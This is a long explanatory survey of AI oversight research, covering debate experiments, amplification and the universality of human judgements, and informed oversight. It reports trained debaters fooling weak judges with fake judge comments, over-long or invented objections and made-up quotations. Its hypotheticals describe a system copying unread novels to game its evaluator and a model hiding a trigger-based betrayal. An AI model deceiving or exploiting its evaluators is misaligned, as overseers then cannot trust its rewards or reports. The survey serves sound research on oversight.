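Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the text that the questions were about from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results with AI debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

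The comparison with consultancy may have made debate look more effective than it is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in one experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a better-calibrated judge, and trained debaters through self-play. Debate was still the only method in which stronger models led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

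Debate is well suited to questions about a text the judge cannot see. If a sentence in the story contradicts the false answer, the honest debater can quote it, and the judge needs no special skill to see that the answer is wrong. The revealed pixels worked the same way. The advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence. A 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues included mathematics, programming and logic questions for which the judge had all the information but lacked skill. On these questions, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

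### When the judge sees everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a less skilled judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. One copy of an AI model, the proposer, gave a solution, and a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic, and the proposer defended its own solution. This setup is called open consultancy because the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

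They measured success with macro-F1, the average of two scores: how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore does badly, even if most solutions are correct. The last column below shows how often judges checked the solution themselves before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge's own checks, consultancy → debate |
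|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Because both conditions failed together, we can't tell from the experiment which matters more. There were also only five pairs, and the gain for the first one fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

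For the successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with debate. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful kind of mistake in training, because it rewards the system for a wrong answer. A good objection gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that made a program fail.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no difference. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, had debaters choose the best of several possible statements as a substitute for training. Adding a critic improved accuracy there too, but optimising the critic through self-play added little. Both results concern tasks where a single counterexample can settle the question, which is rarely true of a transit plan.

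### People who start with the wrong answer

Human judges often already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) extended this to ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, with 507 participants. About half the participants held a false belief that was likely to mislead them. For example, people who believe that supersonic airliners never existed would probably misjudge a claim about American policy towards them. Each participant judged one pair of statements, read what two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote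 about them in three turns of up to 100 words each, and then judged the pair again.

The share of correct judgements rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give 50%, so debate corrected many false beliefs without making the judges very reliable. Combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another did not help.

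The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may have been chance, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs, and debate corrected few of them. The title's contrast between people and AI models is less clear than it sounds, because the better AI judges had fewer mistakes to correct and an instruction to believe something may not work like a real belief. AI judges role-playing particular people in the COVID-19 study reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

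In studies like Carro's, the results depend heavily on what debate is compared with. Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant a side, so it sometimes had to defend false statements. A user of a real system would more likely get the answer the system considers best, as in open consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people working with a strong model under simple oversight procedures did no better overall than people who had open consultancy. It found no published test in which any such procedure had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy in their experiment, but with AI judges.

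### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train systems, and training puts much more pressure on the judge than a single test does. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the system that learned to fool its weak AI judge did so partly by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. When the researchers added a critic and trained it too, this behaviour did not appear. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without a critic. That gain closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an automatic answer checker.

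The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which restored the balance but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. They think that without such restrictions, a system trained through debate will by default learn to exploit the judge. In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections.

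When Kenton and colleagues made the judge much weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the first system reply raised the judge's accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge reached without a reply. Rebuttals may have made no difference for Elasky and colleagues because their critics had not been trained to win and mostly did not make up objections.

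### Finding a flaw and explaining it

Critics can also help people without a full debate. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues also pointed out that a model may recognise that an answer is flawed without being able to explain why. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues extended critiques to computer code. The critiques again helped people find mistakes, but some described problems that did not exist.

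Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on a fixed set of solutions, using the correct answers, to compare detecting errors with persuading a judge. The critic learned to tell right from wrong reasonably well when rewarded for classifying the solutions, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

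A better critic might not solve this. It may have learned from old records that a passenger forecast is too high but have no quotation or counterexample to offer. Planners cannot check its claim without such evidence.

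## Could enough simple human judgements evaluate any answer at all?

When planners cannot check a critic's claim, they can split it further, bring in more people and take more time. Even with unlimited people, each doing one small piece of work, some answers might still be impossible for them to evaluate.

Some jobs can be done by simple judgements if there are enough people to make them. To check that a list of a million numbers is in order, 999,999 people can each compare one number with the next. None of them sees the whole list, but if every pair is in order, so is the list. For other jobs, more people aren't enough. If a million people each look at one dot of a photograph, they can't tell whether the photograph shows a cat unless somebody knows how to combine what they see.

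Universality in this sense is the question of whether groups of people doing small pieces of work become arbitrarily capable as they get larger, or get stuck at some level. Christiano thinks that chimpanzees would get stuck however long they thought, but that most people above some threshold of ability would not.

### Running a program and understanding it

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine once it has that machine's description. Each step is trivial, such as "if you are in state 3 and read a 1, write a 0, move one square to the right and go to state 7". People can follow rules like this, so enough clerks with enough paper can run any program. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word it writes. A billion clerks who each did one operation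 a second would finish a word in a little over three minutes, not counting the time they spent passing results to each other.

This kind of universality does not make the clerks good evaluators. If they run the model that recommends the rail line, they will get the same recommendation without learning anything about the line. The numbers they multiply contain what the model learned from the old records, but none of the clerks knows what any of those numbers stands for. If the recommendation is dishonest, they will still reproduce it exactly. The people who checked the list did equally simple work, but anyone can follow why their small checks add up to a correct verdict.

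The physicist David Deutsch, who also uses the word "universality" in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), is interested in sudden jumps in what a system can do. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine could only calculate tables, but he then realised that a machine that read its settings from punched cards, punched new cards and chose which one to read next could compute anything a human clerk could. Deutsch adds that such jumps depend on correcting errors and so happen only in digital systems. Similarly, a small change to how a group of judges works, such as letting them share notes, might greatly extend what the group can do, but a group whose mistakes build up will achieve little. However, Babbage's machine only had to compute, while an evaluator also has to find out what another system knows.

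### Why each judge should see only simple questions

Christiano wants to give each judge a small piece of the work, even if the judge could handle a larger one, because some inputs mislead people. Having copies of a judge vote does not help if a clever argument would persuade every copy to sabotage the work. Christiano uses the word "attack" for a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, and training a system on approval can amount to a search for attacks.

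He hopes that attacks have to be fairly complicated. Suppose the simplest attack on a person has a complexity of 40 on some scale, and the group can split every question into pieces with a complexity of at most 25. Then no judge sees anything complicated enough to be an attack, so the group is harder to mislead than any of its members. Developers could then combine such groups into a larger one that is even harder to mislead.

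To show how this might work, Christiano imagines someone who behaves badly on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". In a procedure he calls meta-execution, one person sees a single word and answers questions about it, while another knows only that certain words make up a phrase. The group might work out what the phrase means without anyone reading the whole phrase.

To measure complexity, he imagines asking a well-meaning person to pick a question at random. The person might string together random letters or think of something that happened last week. Half the time, the person thinks of a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If this process produces question Q with probability µ(Q), its complexity is

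k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in about a million tries has a complexity of 20 bits.

Splitting a question helps only if the subquestions are simpler by this measure. "When did it happen?" is a good subquestion because many larger questions can lead to it, such as "Did it help cause the Great Depression?" and "Was it a consequence of the Spanish flu?", and each of them makes it more likely to come up.

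If every question leads to 16 subquestions, each one gets 1/2 × 1/16, or 1/32, of the original question's probability. Since 32 is 2⁵, a subquestion that could have come from only one question may be up to five bits more complex than the original. If it could have come from 32 equally likely questions, it is at least as simple as each of them, and with 64 it is at least one bit simpler. So to be guaranteed no more complex than the original, a subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about where it came from. "How many people live within a kilometre of the station?" easily leaves out that much, because it could be about thousands of plans, while a subquestion that repeats all of one plan's assumptions about fares, buses and new housing leaves out too little.

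### How simple is simple enough?

Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would not contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed judge. He feels unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions, and does not know where in between attacks would start to appear.

| Random questions | Complexity | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | About 27 bits | Probably no attack |
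| 10³⁰ | About 100 bits | Unsafe to rely on |

Christiano thinks people could test the lower figure. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He suspects that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance. If so, the ten people would find as many attacks in a year as 20 million to two billion random questions would.

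Even 100 bits allows for little text. A word chosen at random from a list of 1,000 contains about 10 bits, so 100 bits is about ten words and 27 bits is fewer than three. Real questions can be longer because their words are more predictable, but a page about a transit plan almost certainly far exceeds both limits.

Bits also measure how hard somebody has searched for a particular input. When WebGPT picked the best of 64 answers, it applied at most six bits of selection. Picking the most persuasive of 100 million answers would apply up to 27 bits, and training can search harder than that.

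Christiano says that this cannot be the right definition of complexity and that he expects someone to find a better one. He thinks the connections between questions and subquestions will matter. Ideally, every small set of questions would have links to many questions outside it. He later added that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

A group of judges could still be attacked even if every judge in it is safe. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for pointing out that any group able to answer general questions can probably run any program, just as the clerks can. Some input could then make the group run an attacker's program without misleading any single judge. Hackers do something similar when they take control of a computer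 by chaining together harmless fragments of its own software.

For example, an answer about the rail line could contain numbered notes, each telling the reader which note to apply next. Every judge would follow one innocent instruction, and together they would give the answer a high score. Showing each judge less of the input protects that judge, but William Saunders added that it may also make judges less able to notice an attack of this kind.

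### What small pieces lose

People can't break every skill they have into simple judgements. Wei Dai gives the example of translation. A fluent translator has learned from thousands of sentences how two languages correspond, but can use most of this knowledge only by translating. If each judge sees only a few words, the group can't use that knowledge.

The French sentence *Il a posé un lapin à son avocat* means that a man stood up his lawyer, but a group that looks up one word at a time may conclude that he put down a rabbit for his avocado.

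Christiano would keep splitting anyway and accept the loss. His restricted judges would answer only roughly the billion most common questions. Eventually the group might know no French and be able to recommend only consulting a dictionary. He argues that this may be acceptable because expertise is also available in the environment. The group can learn from dictionaries, translated books and human translators, and record what it learns.

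This works for the sentence about the lawyer. A dictionary lists the idiom, so a judge who looks up groups of words will find it, and a collection of translated books would show that the idiom is used about lawyers more often than about avocados. But suppose an AI system translates a business letter accurately, in a tone that the client would find slightly rude. A fluent speaker would notice this at once, but no reference book describes the tone of that particular letter, so the group would have to ask the speaker.

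In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argues that asking the speaker brings back the original problem. If the group shows the speaker the whole letter, something in it might mislead the speaker, and the group would then learn from a misled expert. If it shows only three words at a time, the speaker cannot judge the tone. Christiano acknowledges that the benefits of using outside expertise have to be weighed against the risks, but he thinks his proposal at least separates this problem from the problem of training the system.

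The group could also learn from data, for instance by studying thousands of letters and the replies they received. Dai asks what advantage this has over ordinary machine learning, since the judges would contribute little beyond following instructions. Christiano answers that people would still supply the reasoning that makes the group's picture of the world accurate, so they would understand how it came about. They would have to accept some regularities of the form "when X happens, Y usually follows" without an explanation. For example, the planners might establish from old records that forecasts for a certain type of line are usually too high, without knowing why. But a few people with small questions would have trouble finding a pattern that depends on hundreds of details at once.

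Dai's worry applies to more than translation, because understanding a question also takes knowledge that people cannot spell out. Someone who asks whether a rail line is "worth building" may mean worthwhile for passengers, taxpayers or the whole region. People often notice such an ambiguity without knowing how. If judges also have to divide up the work of interpreting questions and breaking them into parts, they may take the questions too literally without realising it.

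Dai raised a similar difficulty about creative insight in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*. Someone may think about a problem for months before a solution suddenly comes to mind, and be unable to tell others how to search for it. Christiano replied that amplification could search the possibilities too, and gradually train a model to recognise which ones are promising. For example, if a solution consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about a trillion combinations. If the model can settle 20 of the choices from experience with smaller problems, about a million combinations remain. Dai objected that what a model learns from smaller problems may not help with larger ones. Saunders thought that enough of this learning might carry over, but was not sure that this fixed the problem entirely.

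Dai also doubted that a cautious version could compete, because a developer who allows larger pieces will get a better translator. Christiano replied that he was only trying to match particular training methods, such as reinforcement learning, and that he considered learning from a human expert who might be misled a separate problem. This is a reasonable way to limit a research project, but evaluators still have to judge models that have learned from human translators, and those models' translations may rely on knowledge that the restricted group has lost.

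### A small core of reasoning

The restricted judges don't need to know everything if they can find out the rest. Christiano uses the term "core of reasoning" for a set of simple questions that is enough for this. If such a core exists, developers could in principle record people's answers to all its questions in a huge table, then produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning by looking up answers often enough.

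The table might be small enough for people to complete. If they spent 30 seconds on each of a billion questions, the work would take about 8.3 million hours, which is roughly four years of full-time work for 1,000 people. The difficulty is knowing which questions to include.

In computing, the core can be a single logical operation called NAND, which takes two inputs and returns 0 only if both are 1. A four-row table describes it completely, and engineers can build the logic of any digital computer from enough copies of it. Nobody has a comparable core for reasoning. It might include questions such as whether two short claims conflict or what to ask next, but nobody knows whether answers to a billion such questions would be enough to learn physics or interpret an ambiguous request.

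If people are universal at all, some core must exist, since it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. But that core is too large to be useful for security. Christiano wants a much smaller one that gets more competent as the group grows and never starts a harmful search for whatever scores best. He agrees with Dai that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguity at first and would have to get better at it. It would also have to capture how people go about answering deep philosophical questions, though he does not expect it to contain the answers.

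In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders suggested that a community of AI researchers could spend a long time preparing judges for this limited set of questions. Dai thought the judges would then be "human transistors", mechanically carrying out an algorithm that the researchers might as well run on a computer. Christiano argued for still using amplification because a correct algorithm may be far too slow, and amplification could train a model to approximate it quickly. He added that people who see only small inputs can still express much more than hand-written code.

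He guessed that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a core that researchers understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from people. The first kind would be much easier to analyse and verify.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Christiano thought that MIRI, a research institute working on the theory of safe AI, could contribute most by finding an explicit core. In 2018, the institute published its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections to amplification, together with Christiano's replies.

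Yudkowsky compares the proposal to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces fluent replies. Yudkowsky accepts that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. But the person's wishes have no influence on the replies, so if the system orders a meal, the person cannot choose the dish. Similarly, thousands of honest judges who pass messages without seeing the overall picture may be unable to make the group's verdict honest.

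Christiano replied that he had never assumed that a system made of honest parts would be honest. In his view, systems go wrong because of particular kinds of optimisation. He wants to start with people who are not optimising in those ways, and combine them without introducing such optimisation. He admits that this is easy to get wrong. For example, a group might ask what the user wants and then which behaviour would best achieve it. Each question seems harmless, but together they lead the group to search for the most effective behaviour, and it may then treat the user's later objections as an obstacle.

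Yudkowsky also challenged him to explain how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation when each member works for one day, starts with only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. This method for training neural networks uses information about the curvature of the error without writing out the full table of second derivatives, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knows of no everyday picture that would let someone without calculus use the method in a design. He doubts that the group could invent it without running a program that none of its members understood.

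The one-day limit exists because developers could not collect enough training examples if each person took a month. Yudkowsky is more hopeful about a civilisation of capable, long-lived people. Notes can make up for some of the lost time, but each reader still has only a day to learn from them. Nobody in the group will ever grasp an idea that takes a month to understand, so the group can use it only if it splits into parts that people can learn and check separately.

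Christiano expects that even people with little time would eventually arrive at good enough answers. He suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions, then running the experiment. He did not want to use the optimisation example because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

A further objection is that the process can get stuck. Yudkowsky imagines a network that finds somewhat better moves in the board game Go the more rounds it runs. Developers train a new network to jump straight to the state that the original reaches after 100 rounds, run that one for another 200 rounds, and repeat. If the original would have stopped improving at some point, its successors will too, because they get no outside information about which moves are better.

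AlphaGo, which Christiano had offered as a model for amplification, did not have this problem, because the rules of Go determine who has won. A question whose answers people cannot judge has no such rules, so the group must rely on whatever opinion it settles on. Christiano agrees that amplification cannot do better than a person who thinks for as long as necessary, but unlike Yudkowsky, he expects human thought to get far enough before it stops improving.

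Yudkowsky's last worry is that a group may become much more capable than its members and start searching for whatever wins their approval. He would expect it to find ways to manipulate them. Christiano agrees that this would defeat the purpose. He thinks they disagree about whether people can divide up intellectual work without starting such a search.

### What universality would take

An evaluator built from human judgements would be universal in this sense only if some questions were simple enough for people to answer safely and every harder question could be broken down, step by step, into those. Larger groups would also have to keep improving without levelling off, and to understand why an answer is right, so that someone who heard from both the group and the AI system would have no reason to trust the system more. All of this would have to be possible with resources comparable to the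 system's.

No experiment has shown that enough simple human judgements could evaluate any answer. The puzzles in the 2018 amplification experiments came with correct rules for splitting them, and Ought's experiments with people were inconclusive. Larger groups would provide better evidence, but it would be hard to interpret. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, 75% and 77.5% as a group doubles in size three times. Each gain is half the previous one, which suggests a ceiling of 80%. The ceiling might mean that people have reached their limit, or that nobody has yet found a good way to split the questions. If accuracy rose to 99% instead, it would show that the group could handle those tasks, but the next task might still depend on something its members could not split.

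## What must an evaluator know before it can be trusted over the system it evaluates?

A group of judges could answer almost every question well and still evaluate a particular AI system poorly if the judges lack even one fact that the system knows and that should change the score. Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight.

Suppose developers train a system to write original stories. The evaluator is a better critic than the system and has read 99% of all published novels. It gives 6 points to a typical original attempt, 0 to a story it recognises as copied, and 9 to a professional novelist's work that it believes is new. The system scores highest by copying from the 1% of novels the evaluator has not read, so training pushes it to do that. If the evaluator reads more, the 1% will shrink, but the system can still copy from any novels that remain unread.

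Jessica Taylor's *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) describes the problem with two agents. A weak agent A produces an output y, and a strong agent B gives it a reward B(y), which is meant to estimate U(y), the output's real quality. If A cannot predict where B's estimates are too high or too low, A gets the most reward by producing the output that is really best. But A may consider things while choosing y that B never thinks of, even if B is smarter.

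In one example, A completes a Sudoku that has many solutions but gives B only part of the grid. B could have checked the full grid in minutes, but it cannot tell whether this part belongs to any complete solution. B can find solutions of its own, but most of them won't match what A wrote. Another example uses a one-way function, whose input is practically impossible to work out from its output. A is supposed to use only inputs that begin with 111. A knows whether it did, but B sees only the output and has no good way to set the reward.

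B could look at A's reasoning as well as its output, but then B has to understand how A represents what it knows. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, offers a partial solution that assumes a known set of hints, at least one of which would always expose the concealment. For the stories, the set could be a catalogue of novels, since the title of the copied novel would be enough to expose the copying. A small chance of detection can deter copying if the penalty is large. If B picks one title at random from a million and A gains 3 points by copying, A loses on average only if the penalty exceeds 3 million points. Saunders also assumes that A understands this reward scheme correctly, and leaves open how to estimate the chance of detection and how to find a suitable set of hints in general.

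A universal evaluator would know about the copied novel without hints, because the system knows about it. To make this idea precise, *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) proposed a definition called ascription universality. Christiano chose the awkward name partly to mark the definition as preliminary.

### What a computation believes

The easiest way to find out what a question-answering system believes is to ask it. If the evaluator answers that there are probably infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), this method counts that as its belief. The method would miss the beliefs of someone who lies, or of someone who speaks only Spanish and is asked in English. These failures matter less for the evaluator, because people want to use its answers.

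The system under evaluation may not mention the novel, so asking it is not enough to establish what it believes. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to the system, which can be any computation C.

| Method | Observation | Belief ascribed to C |
|---|---|---|
| Take its answers at face value | C says that the rail line will be busy | The line will be busy |
| Assume a goal and work out what C must believe | A chess program that is trying to win steers towards a position | The position favours its side |
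| See how its behaviour depends on the facts | C outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if the number were not prime | 113,327 is prime |
| Look at one condition or one part | C answers differently in English and Spanish | One set of beliefs for each language |

The third method depends on what the program "would have" done if 113,327 were not prime. This is unclear, because 113,327 is prime and could not have been otherwise. Christiano doubts whether the idea can be made precise.

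A method for interpreting what a system knows is reasonable if the method does not supply the knowledge itself. Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's posts in a newsletter in 2020, gives the example of a program that answers "yes" to everything. The program answers "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but concluding that it knows the theorem would be unreasonable, because all the knowledge comes from the person who interprets the answer.

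The evaluator has to know the facts that C knows, but it doesn't have to understand everything C does. In a discussion of informed oversight, Christiano thinks that linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even though running it is much easier than choosing a good line by hand.

### Whose beliefs should an observer adopt?

No evaluator could be more accurate than the system it evaluates about everything, so being better informed cannot require this. True information sometimes makes an estimate worse. A forecaster who learns that a nearby rail line is crowded may raise the forecast for a new line, which then turns out to be empty. The system being evaluated could also be right by luck. If one program prints "P equals NP" and another prints "P does not equal NP", one of them is right about a famous unsolved problem, but nobody has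 any reason to believe it.

Christiano instead compares sets of beliefs from the point of view of an observer, for example the person who has to decide whether to rely on the evaluator. The evaluator's beliefs dominate the system's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ,

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

- X is something uncertain whose possible values lie within fixed limits, such as next year's passenger numbers.
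- E[X] is the observer's best estimate of X, meaning the average over everything the observer considers possible.
- E¹[X] is the evaluator's estimate, and E²[X] is the estimate ascribed to the system.
- Φ(E¹, E²) is something that the observer learns about these two sets of beliefs, such as "the evaluator expects about 4 million passengers and the system expects about 1 million".
- The vertical bar means "given that".

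The left side is what the observer expects X to be after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer, with the same information, expects the evaluator to say. If the observer already knows the evaluator's answer, the right side is that answer. So an observer who hears "4 million" from the evaluator and "1 million" from the system should expect 4 million, even if the observer had a different figure in mind before asking.

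Christiano requires Φ to be simple to define, and adds a technical condition that roughly limits it to information about finitely many estimates. Even with these restrictions, the evaluator will be wrong about some quantities whatever estimate it gives. Suppose X is 1 if the evaluator's estimate of X is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 0.3 makes X equal 1, and an estimate of 0.7 makes it 0. Christiano was not sure he had found exactly the right condition.

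### An example with two bits

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and writes down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. X is 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The observer sees neither bit, and the system sees only the second. The table compares two possible evaluators.

| First bit | Second bit | X | System's estimate | Estimate of an evaluator that sees both bits | Estimate of an evaluator that sees only the first |
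|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The evaluator that sees both bits always gives the true value of X, so the two sides of the condition are equal whatever the observer learns. For example, if the observer learns only that the system's estimate is 1/2, the second bit must be 1. The observer's expected value for X is then 1/2. The evaluator is equally likely to output 0 or 1, so the observer's expected value for its output is also 1/2. The same holds for any other quantity that depends on the two bits, so this evaluator dominates the system.

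The evaluator that sees only the first bit looks acceptable if we ignore the system's output, because X is 1 half the time when the evaluator outputs 1/2. But if the evaluator outputs 1/2 and the system outputs 0, the second bit must be 0, and the observer should conclude that X is 0. The left side of the condition is then 0 and the right side is 1/2. If both output 1/2, both bits are 1, and the observer should be certain that X is 1, although each of them gives it a probability of only 1/2.

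This evaluator is exactly as accurate as the system. Each is right in two of the four cases and off by 1/2 in the other two. Suppose the evaluator could also see 98 bits about other subjects. It would then know 99 bits to the system's one, but it would still fail to dominate the system, because it would lack the one bit that the system knows. The system could not dominate this evaluator either, so two sets of beliefs may each contain information that the other needs.

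### Evaluators that grow with the system

No fixed evaluator can keep up with every computation, so Christiano defines a family of evaluators, A[C], whose resources depend on the computation C being evaluated. The family is ascription universal, for a given observer and language, if for every C the answers of A[C] dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

Christiano wants the evaluator, A[C], to be only slightly more powerful than the computation it evaluates, C. For a version of HCH, he hopes that an evaluator with a budget of kn could dominate a computation with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k were 2, an evaluator with a budget of two million steps could dominate a computation of one million. He compares this overhead to the modest slowdown when Turing's universal machine runs another machine.

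In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on C's complexity, and some part of the evaluator can search perfectly without using any time or compute. That part could be a debate between perfect debaters, or a search through every piece of advice about as long as C's description. In the search, HCH rates how informative each piece of advice is and is given the best one before it answers. If the best advice is "compare chapter 3 with this novel", the evaluator finds it immediately.

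Shah explains that perfect search helps so much because it finds the considerations that matter most. Different computations for estimating the danger from AI might involve fixed-point theorems, neural networks or the response of democratic institutions, and an ordinary evaluator would have to repeat all this work. Even with perfect search, the evaluator has to present the considerations in plain language, which may also be hard. For example, a detailed physical simulation could contain everything that determines whether people are happy without containing the word "happy".

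The practical version lets the evaluator use C itself as a hint instead of relying on perfect search. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters could train alongside the network and share its weights and internal activations throughout. Judges could also look up individual training examples. In the two-bit example, this would be like letting the evaluator look inside the system to find the second bit.

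Christiano does not expect any practical version to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. He thinks all the candidates he lists need additional mechanisms, so developers would need new ideas to build a universal evaluator even if HCH or debate is universal in theory. Looking inside the system also raises the SmartVault problem again, because the evaluator has to translate what it finds into human terms.

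### From trust to a training signal

If dominance holds, it solves the problem of informed oversight in a few steps. Let U(a) be how good an action a really is, and let the reward be the evaluator's estimate of it:

r(a) = E¹[U(a)]

Suppose the system chooses a over b because a earns more.

1. Since r(a) > r(b), the evaluator's estimate of U(a) is higher than its estimate of U(b).
2. Let X = U(a) − U(b). Then E¹[X] > 0.
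3. Tell the observer this, along with anything about the system's beliefs. By dominance, E[X | Φ] = E[E¹[X] | Φ].
4. The right side is an average of positive numbers, so E[X | Φ] > 0.

So the observer, too, should expect a to be better than b, or equally good if the rewards are equal. For example, if the evaluator values new bus lanes at 55 and the rail line at 40, the observer should expect the bus lanes to be better by 15, even after hearing everything the system believes about passengers.

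The third step fails for the copied story. The evaluator gives that story 9 and the original attempt 6, so it estimates X at +3. But an observer who learns that the system believes it copied the story would value the story at 0 and expect X to be −6. Without dominance, information about the system's beliefs can reverse the conclusion.

The argument assumes that some quantity U represents what people want and that the reward is the evaluator's honest estimate of U. It also assumes that the evaluator dominates the system from the observer's point of view, which nobody knows how to establish, and that the system chooses the action with the higher reward. If the system considers only two bad plans, the argument shows only that it chose the better one.

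Another assumption is that the system goes on behaving as it did in training. Shah gives the example of a system that has learned to behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that is extremely hard to factor. Nobody shows it the factors during training. A universal evaluator would know what the system knows during training, but the system may not yet "know" in any useful sense that it will misbehave later.

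As a remedy, Christiano proposes a second system that searches for situations in which the first would behave unacceptably. This second system could describe a situation in which someone has factored the number, without finding the factors itself, and test how the first system responds to the description. The remedy also requires people or AI systems to examine the first system's internal workings, and the search must find every dangerous case.

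### Trusted by whom?

Dominance makes the observer trust the evaluator but doesn't guarantee that the evaluator is right. Christiano thinks this is enough. If C wants to trick the evaluator with a computer design that contains a backdoor, and the trick would work, then A[C] should know about the backdoor. The observer would therefore have no reason to expect the trick to succeed. In reply to questions from Wei Dai, Christiano admits that C could still succeed by luck if it relies on an assumption that the evaluator considers silly but that turns out to be true.

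Different observers may reach different conclusions about universality. A debate that Christiano judges may be universal from his point of view, but he can't say the same of a debate that Alice judges unless he believes that she knows everything he does. In another example, Google's engineers believe that their AI system serves users well, and a user with different beliefs disagrees. Christiano considers such disagreement normal for any product, but he would prefer a definition that doesn't depend on an observer. That would probably require an account of justified belief, which philosophers have long sought without much success.

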